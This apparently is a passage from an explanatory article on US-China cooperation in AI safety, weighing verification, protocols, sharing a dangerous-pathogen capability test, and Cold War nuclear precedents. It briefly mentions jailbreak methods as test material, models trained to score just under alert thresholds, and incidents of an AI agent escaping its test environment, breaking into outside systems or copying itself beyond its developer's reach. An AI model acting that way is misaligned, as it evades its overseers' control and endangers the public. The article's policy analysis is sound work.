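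- The joint work could make AI more capable in general, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up.
- It could expose sensitive information, such as the design of a model or what a government knows about weapons.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of work against these: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are ways to check what another party says about its AI, for example that it has not trained a model above an agreed size. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident or what to do before releasing a model. They conclude that verification mechanisms and protocols may be well suited to cooperation between rivals.

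China and the United States can cooperate on protocols and verification with less risk than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. A protocol describes what people should do, and a government can follow it without learning how anyone else's model works. Verification needs cooperation more than the other areas do, because neither side will trust a checking device that only the other has designed. Joint work on it could happen largely in the open, where experts from both countries can look for hidden flaws. Evaluations are riskier because a good test of a dangerous ability contains some knowledge of that ability. Shared infrastructure is riskier because it gives each side a way into systems that the other relies on.

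Verification research also carries risks. A chip's owner may have to reveal something about how the data centre works to show that the chip has not been used in a forbidden training run, and a device that reports on chips could also be used for spying. The conclusion that the area "may be" suitable applies to research into such methods, and letting a rival install them would be a separate and much larger decision.

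The official talks have so far been limited to protocols, such as the alert channel and the testing practices that Bessent hoped to exchange. Verification does not appear in any of the public accounts of the 2026 meetings.

### The case of a biology test

If a Chinese laboratory asked American testers for their test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the United States would have a real interest in sharing it. An epidemic that began with a Chinese model would not stay in China, and many Chinese models have open weights. But the test has several parts, and sharing them carries different risks.

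| Part of the test | What the Chinese side would gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure: number of attempts, grading, whether safeguards are switched off | Results that both countries can compare | Very little |
| The score that should cause alarm | A common meaning for an alert | Developers could train models to score just below it |
| Questions and expert answers | The ability to run the same test | They show which steps specialists find hard, and could serve as training material |
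| Ways of getting past a model's refusals | A more demanding test | They may work on American products in use |
| An American model's score | Early warning | It reveals a company's position and perhaps an unrepaired weakness |

The first row is the easiest to share, and the Network's first joint exercise showed that it is more useful than it looks. The second row is worth sharing if the two governments want their alert channel to be of any use. Sharing the third and fourth would raise most of the risks on Bucknall and colleagues' list. Britain withheld its biology findings from the public reports on its joint tests with the United States, so neither country seems likely to send the test questions to Beijing.

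Beijing and Washington may not need to share their test questions. Each government could write its own secret questions, follow a common procedure, and tell the other only whether a model had exceeded the agreed limit. The weakness is that neither government could distinguish a false "no" from a true one. A country might hide a bad result to protect a leading company, or its questions might be too easy.

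Verification research might narrow that gap. In principle, a sealed computer could run one country's questions on the other's model and release only the final score, so that neither side saw the other's secrets. Both would have to trust the computer, including its chips and whoever made them. Models with open weights are simpler to check because American testers can download them and run their own questions, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models for other abilities. Closed models are harder to check, and the most capable ones are American, so on this subject China would have to rely on what the United States tells it.

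### What sceptics say, and the nuclear precedent

Sceptics have two main objections to cooperation on AI safety. The first is that it helps the other side build more capable models. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product and a better weapon, and a specialist who explains how to test for a skill will often reveal how to bring it out. The second is that nobody can check a promise about AI. Satellites can find a missile silo, but a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves video, and a finished model fits on a few disks. Under an agreement, the more careful government would therefore slow down while its rival did not.

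Bucknall and colleagues argue that the first objection applies only to some kinds of cooperation. Sharing a phone number, a definition of a serious incident or a rule for grading answers gives away almost nothing. The second objection is a strong argument against relying on a promised limit today. It is a weaker argument against an alert channel, since a government that receives no warning is no worse off than before, provided it does not treat the lack of a warning as evidence of safety. It also supports research on verification, because there is not yet a way to check such promises.

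Supporters of cooperation often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the safety of nuclear weapons. In the 1960s American officials told Moscow about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, because they judged that Americans would also be safer if no rogue officer could fire a Soviet bomb. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). In the 1990s, however, Washington declined to help when China showed interest in the same kind of lock, partly for fear of revealing too much about the design of its own weapons.

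Even the successful case fits AI imperfectly. Better control of a model usually makes it more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The two governments also owned all the weapons and could order their armed forces to fit the locks. Private companies own most frontier models, some publish the weights, and a safety method helps only if every company uses it.

Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the new AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. A closer parallel is their agreement of September 1971, in which each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. The negotiators could define the event because everyone knew what a nuclear detonation was. But an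 AI agent that leaves its test environment may go unnoticed for days, and the engineers who find it may disagree about whether it was dangerous.

That makes a definition harder to write, but not impossible. The two governments could start with events already familiar from 2026, such as a model breaking into outside systems without instructions or copying itself beyond its developer's reach, and neither would have to disclose how any model works. The 1971 agreement took effect without inspectors, and its parties traded far less with each other than China and the United States do now.
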